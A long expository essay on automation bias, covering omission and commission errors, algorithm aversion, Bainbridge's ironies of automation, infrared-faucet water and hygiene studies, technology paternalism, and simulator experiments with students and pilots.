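# Automation bias: how people defer to automated systems, from infrared faucets to decision aids

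## What automation bias is and what automated systems assume about their users

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, when available evidence points the other way. Early research was mostly about pilots and their cockpit instruments. Later research has also covered doctors, drivers, civil servants and people who write with chatbots.

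A public faucet with an infrared sensor and no handle leaves its user no decision to make. If the sensor misses their hands, they can't turn on the water manually. An insurance clerk handling claims that software has already marked "pay" or "refuse" still formally makes the decision. But if the clerk confirms all forty claims in a queue without opening a file, each refusal goes out under the clerk's name even though no person has considered it.

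Only the clerk using the claims software can show automation bias, since the person using the faucet has nothing to accept or reject. The faucet is still relevant because its designer, like the software's designer, had to guess what sort of person would use it.

### The errors and their names

A driver who follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign shows automation bias. The app is a decision aid, a system that alerts, scores or recommends while a person formally makes the decision.

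People make two kinds of error with decision aids. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a spell-checker leaves "form" unmarked where the writer meant "from" and the writer sends the letter without noticing. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation despite available contrary evidence, as when a spell-checker suggests replacing a colleague's surname with a dictionary word and the writer accepts, although an email from the colleague showing the correct name is open on the screen.

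Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. For example, an employee whose payslip has been right every month for six years stops reading it, so if payroll then makes a mistake, the employee will take a while to notice. Researchers disagree about whether complacency differs from automation bias. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experimental studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe a split between those who stress different causes and those who see the same lapses of attention and judgement behind both. Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably. There is a case for keeping them apart, because complacency concerns how closely people watch, and a person can read every page of a file and still accept software output that contradicts it.

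Over-reliance means following a system more than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance means following it less. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home under a black sky because the weather app shows sun is over-relying on the app. Someone who has ignored the app ever since it missed one storm is under-relying on it. Older engineering literature calls over-reliance "misuse", a term Parasuraman and Riley defined in 1997, and under-reliance "disuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an industrial case of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, undermining their benefit.

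Psychologists first studied automation bias in earlier machines, but it also occurs with AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list it among the risks that general-purpose AI poses to human autonomy in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research with advisers from over 30 countries. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they held favourable attitudes toward AI, or if correcting it took extra effort. The effort result complicates the usual explanation that people defer to machines because they trust them, since someone who leaves an error to save work may not believe the machine at all.

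The same survey describes a similar pattern in a study of people who wrote with a chatbot's help. Both their text and their own opinions shifted toward what the chatbot suggested. Calling this automation bias stretches the term somewhat, because there may be no contrary evidence to ignore on a matter of opinion.

### When following a machine is a mistake

Whether deferring to an automated system is an error depends on how accurate the system is, how accurate the person would be alone, what evidence is available, and how much time and effort a check would take.

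If a pharmacist's dosing software is right more often than the pharmacist's memory, following it will harm fewer patients than insisting on personal judgement. But if the software lists a patient's weight as 7 kilograms and the patient at the counter is a grown man, its average accuracy no longer matters much, because the pharmacist can see that this case is not typical. In a less clear case, the pharmacist could phone the prescribing doctor, which takes ten minutes while a queue forms. The call is worth the delay for a heart drug but may not be for a mild skin cream, and skipping it would then be reasonable even if the dose later turned out to be slightly off.

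A bad outcome therefore cannot establish bias by itself. A pharmacist who follows a system that is right 999 times in 1,000, with nothing in view to contradict it, and who then meets the thousandth case, has had bad luck. (Whether a human reviewer improves the combined result is a further calculation, which also depends on which errors the reviewer catches.)

People seldom know these quantities while they are working. Romeo and Conti describe the goal as appropriate reliance, which means relying on automation when its information is accurate and avoiding it when it is not. This advice is not much use during a shift, since a person who could already tell which outputs were accurate would hardly need the system. People can match their trust to the system's record and look for evidence about the case in front of them. The conditions that make both harder are predictable. Earlier reviews that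 Romeo and Conti draw on found that undue trust grows as outputs become harder to verify, and that high accuracy can increase the bias because users stop examining a system they consider reliable.

### Rejecting good advice

Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* that human operators often under-use automated aids as well as over-relying on them. One form of this under-use is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice, typically after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people.

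Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested it in five studies. In the main task, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real past students had done, using details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In the first study, some participants first saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants next to the true results. Others made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten applicants.

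The model clearly forecast better than people did. Its predictions correlated with the students' actual success at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the human forecasts, and in the first study it would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat them, although in one of the four studies that compared the groups, the difference for these people could have been due to chance. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing the human forecaster's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues compare a driver who shrugs off their own bad detour with one who stops trusting a GPS after it suggests the same detour.

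The participants were visitors to a university laboratory and online workers, playing for a few dollars, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital or a control room. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) cites some evidence from business, a survey of 240 firms in which many used no algorithms for forecasting and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. However, better-run firms may be both more likely to use algorithms and better at forecasting.

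Algorithm aversion is compatible with automation bias. Participants who had never seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster, but no longer did once they saw it make mistakes. The same person could plausibly trust a new system too much at first and too little after its first visible failure.

### Systems that act, recommend or alert

How much a person can correct depends on what the system does without them.

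Some systems act, as when the faucet opens or a bank's software blocks a card. The user can override such a system only through a control that the designer included, such as an off switch or a manual mode, or afterwards, by complaining to someone who can reverse the result. People do use a manual mode where one exists. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where the managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

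Other systems make recommendations, such as a diagnosis, a credit score or a draft reply, and nothing happens until a person agrees. In principle the user can override any recommendation, but doing so may take time, require an explanation to a supervisor, and bring blame if the software turns out to have been right. If the user confirms every recommendation, as the insurance clerk does, the system is in effect acting on its own, although on paper the user still decides.

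Some systems, such as smoke alarms and spell checkers that underline words in red, only alert users and leave the response to them. Users can dismiss any alert, but when the system misses a problem, they have no alert to evaluate. They can catch the problem only by checking without being prompted, which is the work the system was meant to save them.

Many products combine several kinds of automation. An email program moves some messages to the spam folder, suggests replies to others and puts a warning banner on a few, and the user's ability to correct the program is different in each case.

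### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

A manual switch helps only if the person using it can still do the job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why that ability fades in a 1983 paper about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument begins with the designer, who may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to include the rare, hard cases, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. Parasuraman and Riley later used the term "automation abuse" for automating functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance. They observed that it makes the operator's role a by-product of the automation.

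Operators used to practise on the easy cases that automation now handles. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. These skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when taking over. By then, something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. The expert also lacks a sense of what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency doesn't leave time for that.

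Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it, and Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task". She cited vigilance research from 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the plant's owners installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, no person can check those decisions in real time.

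Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. If Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) are right, even training is not a safe remedy. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, they take her "irony" to mean a solution that makes its problem bigger, and they apply the idea to training and procedures as well as to automation.

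Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own. The little recent evidence on lost skill is consistent with what she expected. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

### Two presumptions about the user

These designs reflect two different assumptions about people. Under a presumption of irresponsibility, designers and rule-makers treat every user as careless or at fault, and remove or restrict the user's control. The phrase comes from the writer Matthew Crawford's complaint about infrared faucets, which Burke (2009) quotes with some exasperation in *I For One Welcome My New Infrared Faucet Overlord*. Under a presumption of responsibility, designers and rule-makers rely on the user to watch, check and correct the system, and blame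 the user who does not.

One system can make opposite assumptions about different users. In a company's expenses software, for example, an employee who lost a taxi receipt cannot submit the claim, whatever the reason, because the designer has treated everyone in that position as careless or dishonest. The employee's manager gets sixty claims on a Friday afternoon, each with a green tick and an "approve" button. The company's rules treat the manager as having read all sixty, and if an auditor later finds a false one, the manager will have to explain it.

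In Bainbridge's control room, the designer makes both presumptions about the same person. The designer considers the operator too unreliable for normal running and automates it, but then relies on the operator to catch the failures.

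## The infrared faucet, which assumes that users are careless

In an infrared faucet, a proximity sensor near the spout controls an electric valve. The valve opens when the sensor detects hands and closes a few seconds after they leave. On most models the user cannot change the flow or the temperature.

Matthew Crawford objects to the device in *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2009), a defence of manual work. Crawford has a doctorate in political philosophy and left a Washington think tank to open a motorcycle repair shop. The passage on faucets is short (pp. 55–56), and readers disagree about it. Object Guerilla, who designs and builds furniture, shares Crawford's frustration in a 2012 review, *shop class as soulcraft*. Timothy Burke, in *I For One Welcome My New Infrared Faucet Overlord*, found the passage so overwrought that it soured much of the book for him.

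### From some careless users to all users

Crawford describes a man who waves his hands under a faucet in a public bathroom, gets no water and wonders why there is no handle. Crawford accepts the designer's reason for leaving it out, that some people don't turn manual faucets off. But the designer cannot tell who those people are, so everyone gets the faucet meant for them. Crawford calls this a "blanket presumption of irresponsibility". He also claims that the sensor "installs" carelessness as well as responding to it, and gives it "the status of normalcy". People who would have turned the water off themselves no longer get to do so, which Crawford regards as a kind of infantilisation.

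Losing the chance to close a tap matters to Crawford because he thinks people want an intelligible world "so we can be responsible for it", as he writes earlier in the book. In a later essay on the same faucets, quoted in National Review's *The Coddling of the American Behind*, he argues that freeing people from involvement with their own things leaves "fewer occasions for the experience of direct responsibility". A single tap seems a minor loss, so his argument depends on there being many such devices. The National Review article also quotes the political theorist Patrick Deneen on a society where lights switch themselves off and toilets flush themselves, so that people behave responsibly without having to think about why.

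One reading of Crawford's claim that sensors make carelessness normal is that whoever chose the sensors has set a low standard for everybody. This is hard to refute, but the same reasoning would condemn many harmless things. A shopkeeper who locks up at night treats every passer-by as a possible burglar, but nobody concludes from this that burglary is normal. Crawford could reply that someone with a key can open a lock, whereas even the most careful user can't bypass a faucet's sensor.

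He may also mean that people who never have to turn off a tap lose the habit. Testing this factual claim would require a study of whether people who are used to sensors leave manual taps running more often. The passage contains no such evidence.

### How much a handle controls

Burke asks what agency a person gains by turning a handle when a massive infrastructure brings the water. Crawford concedes the point in a footnote, and Burke suspects that Crawford felt sheepish on rereading the passage. Burke also considers the line between acceptable and unacceptable automation arbitrary. In the discussion under the post, he argues that Crawford presents a matter of taste as a matter of freedom. People may well prefer machines they can work by hand, as some prefer slow food, but in Burke's view they should admit it is a preference.

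The concession weakens Crawford's argument less than Burke suggests. Someone using a handle doesn't control the reservoir, but does decide how fast water runs into one basin and when it stops, which are the things the sensor's designer wants to manage. Measuring water use could show whether the user's control over them makes a difference.

### What happened to water use

Gauley and Koeller (2010), in *Sensor-Operated Plumbing Fixtures*, measured water use on one floor of an office building in Tampa, Florida, between 2007 and 2009. Their meter was on the cold-water pipe to the men's and women's washrooms, so it also measured water used by toilets and urinals. With manual faucets, the washrooms used an average of 654 gallons a day over almost a year. Sensor faucets replaced the manual ones in January 2008, and the average over the next 127 days was 856 gallons a day, 31% more.

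The 654 gallons already included any water wasted by taps left on. The sensors should have ended that waste, but water use still rose. If the new faucets caused the increase, they used more extra water than people had wasted by leaving taps on.

Koeller and Gauley (2012) offer an explanation. A sensor faucet opens fully every time, and those in Tampa then ran at about 1.2 gallons a minute. People rarely open a manual faucet all the way, possibly to avoid splashing, and typically use it at much less than 0.8 gallons a minute. The designer removed the handle to stop a few people from wasting water, but everyone else had been using it to limit the flow. This supports Crawford better than anything in his own passage, because the people he defends had been saving water without thinking about it.

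The Tampa study was small and had no control group, such as a second floor that kept its manual faucets, so a change in the number of people at work could explain some of the difference. The manual period also included a summer, while the sensor period ran from January to June. But water use fell by only about 6% the following summer, which Gauley and Koeller attribute mostly to holidays, so the season explains little of the 31% rise.

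The unmetered hot water is a bigger problem. Gauley and Koeller left it out because they thought it was a very small part of the total, since only faucets use it. If faucets use so little, it is surprising that changing them added 202 gallons a day, roughly what one new faucet would deliver running continuously for 2 hours and 47 minutes. Perhaps the new faucets mixed in less hot water than people had with the old two-handle ones. The cold meter would then have shown a rise even if total use had stayed the same.

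Two earlier studies that Koeller and Gauley cite make this less likely to be the full explanation. Thames Water followed 240 taps at London's Millennium Dome for a year and found that visitors used about 0.9 litres each at manual taps and 1.8 at infrared ones. A late-1990s study of solar water heating, which did measure hot water, found that consumption was 58% higher with sensor faucets than with manual ones.

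Nobody on the Tampa floor seems to have minded the sensors. The researchers asked the maintenance staff several times, and the staff reported no problems with the faucets and only positive comments from office workers. These reports are second-hand, but they give no sign of the anger that Crawford attributes to the man in the bathroom.

The largest change in the project came from a repair. Before the comparison began, Gauley and Koeller noticed that the toilets had the wrong internal parts and were using 3.5 gallons a flush instead of 1.6. Fitting the right parts cut the washrooms' water use from 1,312 gallons a day to 654. When sensors later controlled the flushing as well as the faucets, water use rose to 1,243 gallons a day.

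At a lower flow rate, sensor faucets can use less water than manual ones. Harmon (2016), in *Do automatic water faucets actually save water?*, metered one sink in a men's restroom and one in a women's at California State University, Sacramento. Each had a manual faucet for 14 days and then a sensor faucet for 14 days, both limited to 0.5 gallons a minute. Together, the two sinks used 372 gallons with the manual faucets and 256 with the sensor faucets, or 31% less. Since the flow limits were equal, the sensors may have saved water by shutting it off while people soaped their hands.

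Harmon checked that about 60 people an hour entered each restroom at busy times in both periods. However, the meters covered only the right-hand sink on each counter, so if some people avoided the new faucet and washed at another sink, that would have counted as a saving. The manufacturer lent the sensor faucets, but Harmon's figures do not make a good financial case for them. Each faucet cost $378 to buy and install and saved $5.10 in water and sewage charges over a 170-day academic year, so it would take 74 academic years to pay for itself. That estimate leaves out battery changes, which cost $54.45 every five years, more than the faucet saved over the same period.

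Koeller and Gauley mention other studies in which manual and sensor faucets used virtually the same amount of water once both had a 0.5-gallon limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency writes in *WaterSense at Work* (2023) that sensors "may or may not provide additional water savings", depending on how people used the faucets before.

The agency recommends the 0.5-gallon limit for public restrooms whether the faucet has a sensor or a handle. An aerator that limits the flow to this rate screws onto the spout and costs $5 to $10. A manual tap left on for an hour wastes 132 gallons at 2.2 gallons a minute, but 30 with the aerator. A building owner can thus greatly reduce the water wasted through carelessness and still let people turn the water on and off themselves.

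### Germs on the handle

Two of Burke's readers thought Crawford had missed the sensor's purpose, which is to spare people from touching a handle that others have touched with dirty hands. If they are right, the designer may not have been thinking about careless users at all. It is fair to assume that a stranger's hands may be dirty in a public restroom, and careful users have as much reason as anyone to want a faucet they don't have to touch. Another reader added that the sensor has to work well. If people must wave so close to the spout that some of them brush against it, the faucet spreads dirt from one user to the next.

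This is a good reply to Crawford, but the evidence for the hygiene benefit is weaker than one might expect. In *The Role of Sensor-Activated Faucets in Surgical Handwashing Environment* (2020), Mazzotta, Girolamini and colleagues note that no data link non-touch taps to fewer hospital-acquired infections. Some hospitals have found more bacteria in the water from these taps.

The best-known case is Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. In *Electronic-eye faucets*, Sydnor, Bova and colleagues (2012) compared 20 newly installed electronic faucets with 20 existing manual ones in nearby rooms, across two psychiatric units and one medical unit. They tested the water for *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes a form of pneumonia called Legionnaires' disease. The bacterium grew in 54 of 108 cultures from the electronic faucets (50%) and 11 of 75 from the manual ones (15%), according to *Hold your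 water* (2011). After the hospital flushed the system with chlorine dioxide, it grew in 4 of 28 cultures from the electronic faucets and 1 of 30 from the manual ones, numbers too small to say much about the remaining difference.

All the faucets drew on the same water source, so the water itself is an unlikely explanation. CIDRAP News' *Electronic faucets in hospitals may raise infection risks* (2011) reports that the team took two electronic faucets apart and found *Legionella* on every component. Sydnor suspected the five parts that a manual faucet doesn't have. But the team tested only one brand, and its electronic faucets were new while the manual ones were not. The 183 cultures also came from just 40 faucets, so many were repeat samples, and the comparison is less certain than the number of cultures would suggest.

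Hospital engineers and infection-control specialists objected when Sydnor presented the results in 2011. In a joint statement, their professional associations noted that the study had not yet been peer-reviewed, though it was before its publication the following year. They cited several studies that had traced patients' infections to manual faucets, and one in which the only contaminated sample came from a manual faucet. They also suggested causes other than the sensor: low flow flushes a faucet less thoroughly, water stagnates in any faucet that people seldom use, and bacteria form films on the rubber and plastic in the valve. They advised assessing each building's risks before choosing a type of faucet.

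Other hospitals have had results like those at Johns Hopkins, some with a larger difference between electronic and manual faucets. CIDRAP News describes a French study that found *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common hospital pathogen, in 39% of samples from electronic faucets and 1% from manual ones. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa in premise plumbing of large buildings* summarises another study, in which all ten electronic faucets and none of the ten manual ones carried the bacterium after three months. An older North Dakota study found higher bacterial counts in only one of the two electronic brands it tested, which suggests the details of the valve matter more than the sensor.

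The Italian results are also hard to attribute to the sensors. Mazzotta and colleagues took 55 samples before and 55 after three hospitals replaced sensor faucets at surgical sinks with manual levers, and *Legionella* fell significantly. But the old faucets also had valves that mixed hot and cold water to a temperature at which bacteria grow well, and the hot water was hotter after the change.

None of these studies measured how many germs people spread by touching faucet handles, which was what worried Burke's readers. People catch *Legionella* by inhaling droplets, so finding it in the water is not evidence about spread by touch. Sydnor also stressed that healthy people tolerate the levels her team found. Johns Hopkins went back to manual faucets in its clinical areas but kept the sensors in its public restrooms, where the hygiene argument is still plausible and largely untested.

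### Whether automation makes people careless

William Jou and three colleagues at Stanford University came close to testing Crawford's claim about habit, though they were not writing about him. In *A Wizard-of-Oz Experiment to Demonstrate Water Reduction and User Training* (2019), they asked people to wash dishes three times. In the first round, the faucet was ordinary. In the second, participants believed it was adjusting itself to their washing style, but Jou was hidden nearby, controlling the flow and temperature by hand based on the habits he had observed in each person. In the third, the faucet was ordinary again, and the researchers told participants so, according to ASME's *Study Suggests Automated Faucets Could Influence Human Behavior While Conserving Water*.

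Participants used 26.5% less water in the second round than in the first. When the ordinary faucet was back, they still used 10.9% less, although they didn't know that the experiment was about saving water. If automation always eroded responsible habits, their water use should have returned to its old level or exceeded it.

Some of the drop could be due to practice, since these percentages compare people with their own first wash. To check for this, the researchers had a control group wash dishes three times without Jou's help, and concluded that the faucet had changed people's behaviour. A more serious limit is that the third wash followed soon after the second, so the results don't show whether the habit would last until the next week.

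Jou's faucet also differed from the one Crawford complains about. It responded to the person using it and showed people that they could get dishes clean with less water than they were used to. According to Stanford, most people guessed that they used about a gallon per wash, but the researchers had to empty a 14-gallon bucket between rounds. An on-off sensor in an airport restroom doesn't show people that they can use less. The experiment therefore refutes the general claim that automation must make people careless, but the narrower claim about infrared faucets could still be true.

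### Technology paternalism and the right to the last word

What annoyed Crawford was already called technology paternalism when his book came out. In *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) wrote about ubiquitous computing, the idea that networked computers would disappear into everyday objects. Paternalism usually means that an authority restricts people's choices for their own good. Spiekermann and Pallas extend the term to machines that act by themselves and whose coded rules may leave people no way to overrule them. One of their examples is a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt. They attribute the paternalism to the engineers and marketers behind a product and the regulators who influence its design.

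Their remedy is a "right for the last word". Nova, in *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, quotes their recommendation that people should generally be able to overrule a technology's decisions, and that designers should consider any exception very carefully. A car that won't start for a drunk driver might be one such exception. Nova adds that rules based on people's habits fail when the habits change. For example, a system might call an ambulance because a grandmother hasn't opened her fridge for two weeks, when she is only visiting her grandson.

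Spiekermann and Pallas see a difficulty with their own proposal. Control takes attention, because each override is one more thing for users to notice and operate, but ubiquitous computing was supposed to make that attention unnecessary.

The public faucet fits their concept imperfectly. By saving water, the sensor saves the building money and perhaps helps preserve the local reservoir, so it restricts users more for other people's good than for their own. Their definition also concerns machines that "cannot be overruled by object owners". The owner of a public faucet can adjust the sensor or shut off the supply, but the person washing their hands usually doesn't own the faucet. The right to the last word would help that person only if it belonged to users as well as owners.

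A manual valve next to the sensor would be enough to give users that right. It would also let people shut off the water in a failure that National Review points out, in which the sensor sticks, the water keeps running, and even a careful bystander cannot stop the waste that the faucet was built to prevent.

Users sometimes gain more control over such technology than its designers intended. In *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007) studied British road maintenance firms that were introducing tracking and sensing devices. Managers might present a satellite tracker in a van as a safety measure, while the driver might see it as a means of control, a toy or a status symbol. Both workers and managers cited health and safety to get what they wanted. Kinder and colleagues conclude that paternalism alone doesn't describe the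 situation, because both sides keep struggling over who controls the device. They also ask whether a workplace was paternalistic before the technology arrived, in which case the device only enforces existing rules. A washroom visitor has much less bargaining power than a road worker, and will probably just try another sink if the faucet doesn't respond.

Being unable to override a system is far more serious when it treats people as at fault in legal or financial matters, as in Post Office Horizon and Robodebt, where officials presumed that the computer's figures were right. An override button would be little use to someone who learns of a decision only after it has taken effect. Martina Kolpondinos accounts for this in a 2026 article, summarised in Garden Patch's *Kolpondinos (2026) Technology Paternalism*, by supplementing the ability to override a system with the ability to contest its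 decisions, inspect how it reached them and leave it altogether. Kolpondinos also observes that restrictions in the name of safety are especially hard to challenge, because anyone who questions them risks looking irresponsible.

### Handle, sensor and foot pedal

Crawford writes as if the choice were between a handle and a sensor. One of Burke's readers remembered a third design, a sink in a men's room at Cornell University with one foot pedal for hot water and one for cold.

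| Design | What the designer assumes about users | What the user controls | If the user walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | They will turn the water off | Start, stop, flow and usually temperature | Water runs until someone closes the tap |
| Infrared sensor | They may leave the water on, or should not have to touch anything | Where they hold their hands | Water stops after a few seconds |
| Foot pedals | They may leave the water on, but can judge when they need it and how warm | Start, stop and the mix of hot and cold | Water stops at once |

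With a handle, the user has to turn off the water, much as a driver using driver assistance has to watch the road. The designer of a pedal faucet, like the designer of a sensor faucet, doubts that people will turn the water off, and also leaves them nothing to touch with their hands. But the water runs because someone is pressing the pedal, so the faucet doesn't need a sensor to detect whether anyone is there. Burke's reader found the pedal sink delightful and, more than a decade later, had never come across another.

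Pedals and levers are used in more specialised places, such as some surgical sinks, which have a long lever that staff work with an elbow or a foot. The EPA also suggests foot-operated valves for kitchens, so that people can pause the water while scrubbing and restart it at the same temperature. But pedals are a poor choice for someone in a wheelchair. A person with arthritis may find a sensor easier than a handle, and for that person the automatic faucet adds control.

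## Simulated cockpits and the early measurements of automation bias

Unlike someone using an infrared faucet, a pilot whose computer reports an engine fire can check the report against the engine's gauges on the same panel and overrule it. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier set out to measure how often people in that position check the gauges, and what happens when they don't.

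### An aid that raised scores and caused new errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator on a desktop computer. Each completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which needed almost constant attention. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond. The eight flights included 100 of these events.

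Half the students also had a decision aid, a message panel that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka's team programmed it to miss six events and to give a wrong instruction on six others. They warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. At the end, every aided student still remembered that the gauges were always right. If the aid and a gauge disagreed, the only sensible choice was to follow the gauge, which was on the same screen.

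The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18. Both groups saw identical gauges, so the aid must have caused most of these omission errors. The aided students also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one aided student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

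Yet the aided students got more events right overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) write in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?*, their journal article on the experiment, that students without the aid outperformed those with it "on a monitoring task". Both results are true because they cover different events. The unaided students did far better on the six unannounced events, which measure how well people watch when nothing prompts them. The total measures the whole job, including the 88 events on which the aid was right.

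| What the aid did | Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is the total minus the other two unaided scores. Without an aid, students had no wrong instruction to follow, so they seem to have received full marks on those events by default, but the aided group still scored higher overall.

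When the aid was right, users handled about 11 more events correctly than they would have without it, and when it failed, they handled about 6 fewer. Each correct announcement therefore added about 0.13 of a correctly handled event, and each failure removed about 0.52. At those rates, the aid would stop being useful once it was wrong about one event in five. The rates would probably change, though, since people who see an aid fail that often are likely to follow it less. The total also counts every event equally, but in a real cockpit an unnoticed engine fire matters more than a late radio call.

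The scoring was slightly uneven too. Skitka counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing an unannounced event, while the 88 ordinary events required the right button. Unaided students noticed 97% of the unannounced events but responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary ones, so the aid may have helped mainly by telling people which button to press.

The trade publication Aviation Today reported the error rates from this experiment but not the totals. Students with the aid erred 65% of the time when its instructions were wrong, and they erred on 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for unaided students. A pilot who read only that account could reasonably have concluded that the students would have been better off without the aid.

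The students followed the aid over gauges that they knew to be right, even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%.

### Pilots and false engine fires

Students at a desktop computer have little training and nothing at stake. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes an earlier simulation in which professional pilots faced an engine emergency. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), an automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

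People often cite these percentages without saying how many pilots or crews were tested. Jovchevski and colleagues refer to 75% of pilots and Aviation Today to 75% of crews, but neither gives a count. Three crews out of four and one out of four would produce the same figures, and a difference between groups that small could easily be due to chance. The simulation is good evidence that trained pilots can make this error, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

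In a later simulation, pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point, a computer message warned of an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but according to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

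The pilots' memories may explain part of this contradiction. In their 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who recalls seeing a fire confirmed on another instrument has no reason to think they broke their own rule. Jovchevski and colleagues also note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors than the less experienced ones.

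### A second crew member, a prompt and a warning

Airliners carry two pilots, partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. To test whether a second person helps, Skitka put 48 students in the simulator alone and another 96 in pairs. The pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone.

This is weaker evidence against real crews than it sounds. In each pair, only the "pilot" pressed the buttons, and the "co-pilot" had 75 multiplication problems to solve while helping to watch the screen. Professional crews train to divide such work. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA simulation in which two-person crews of pilots also showed automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

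In the same experiment, Skitka's team told one group of students beforehand that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another group that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Students in the first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 in the second and 2.59 in the third. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, which made no measurable difference.

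None of this reduced omission errors, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the published version of the study. One possible reason is that no message appears when the aid misses an event, whereas a wrong instruction puts a message on the screen that may remind people of the warning.

### Making people answer for the result

If people check less because the aid seems to be in charge, making them answer for the outcome might help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in 2000. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, students who had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Students who had to account only for their joystick tracking did not improve in this way, since they had been given a reason to concentrate on the joystick rather than the gauges.

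In the 1998 study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

The two studies are compatible if pilots already expect to answer for their flying, since an experimenter's instruction would then add much less to an airline captain's sense of responsibility than to a student's. The result about pilots' attitudes is harder to interpret, because the researchers found it in an analysis after the experiment and had not assigned anyone to feel accountable. Careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to describe themselves as accountable.

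This is not very encouraging for a company that relies on a presumption of responsibility, because making someone responsible by adding a line to their job description resembles the part of the pilot study that failed. The student results suggest that it also matters what people must answer for. A claims clerk whose manager asks only about the number of files closed has the same incentive as the student who had to account only for the joystick.

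### Shortcuts, trust and attention

None of these results explains why someone would follow an aid against a gauge they know to be right. Mosier and Skitka's explanation is that people use the aid as a mental shortcut. Because checking takes effort and the aid is usually right, people rely on its message instead of looking for other information. On this account, they follow the aid without consulting the gauge, rather than weighing the two and choosing the aid.

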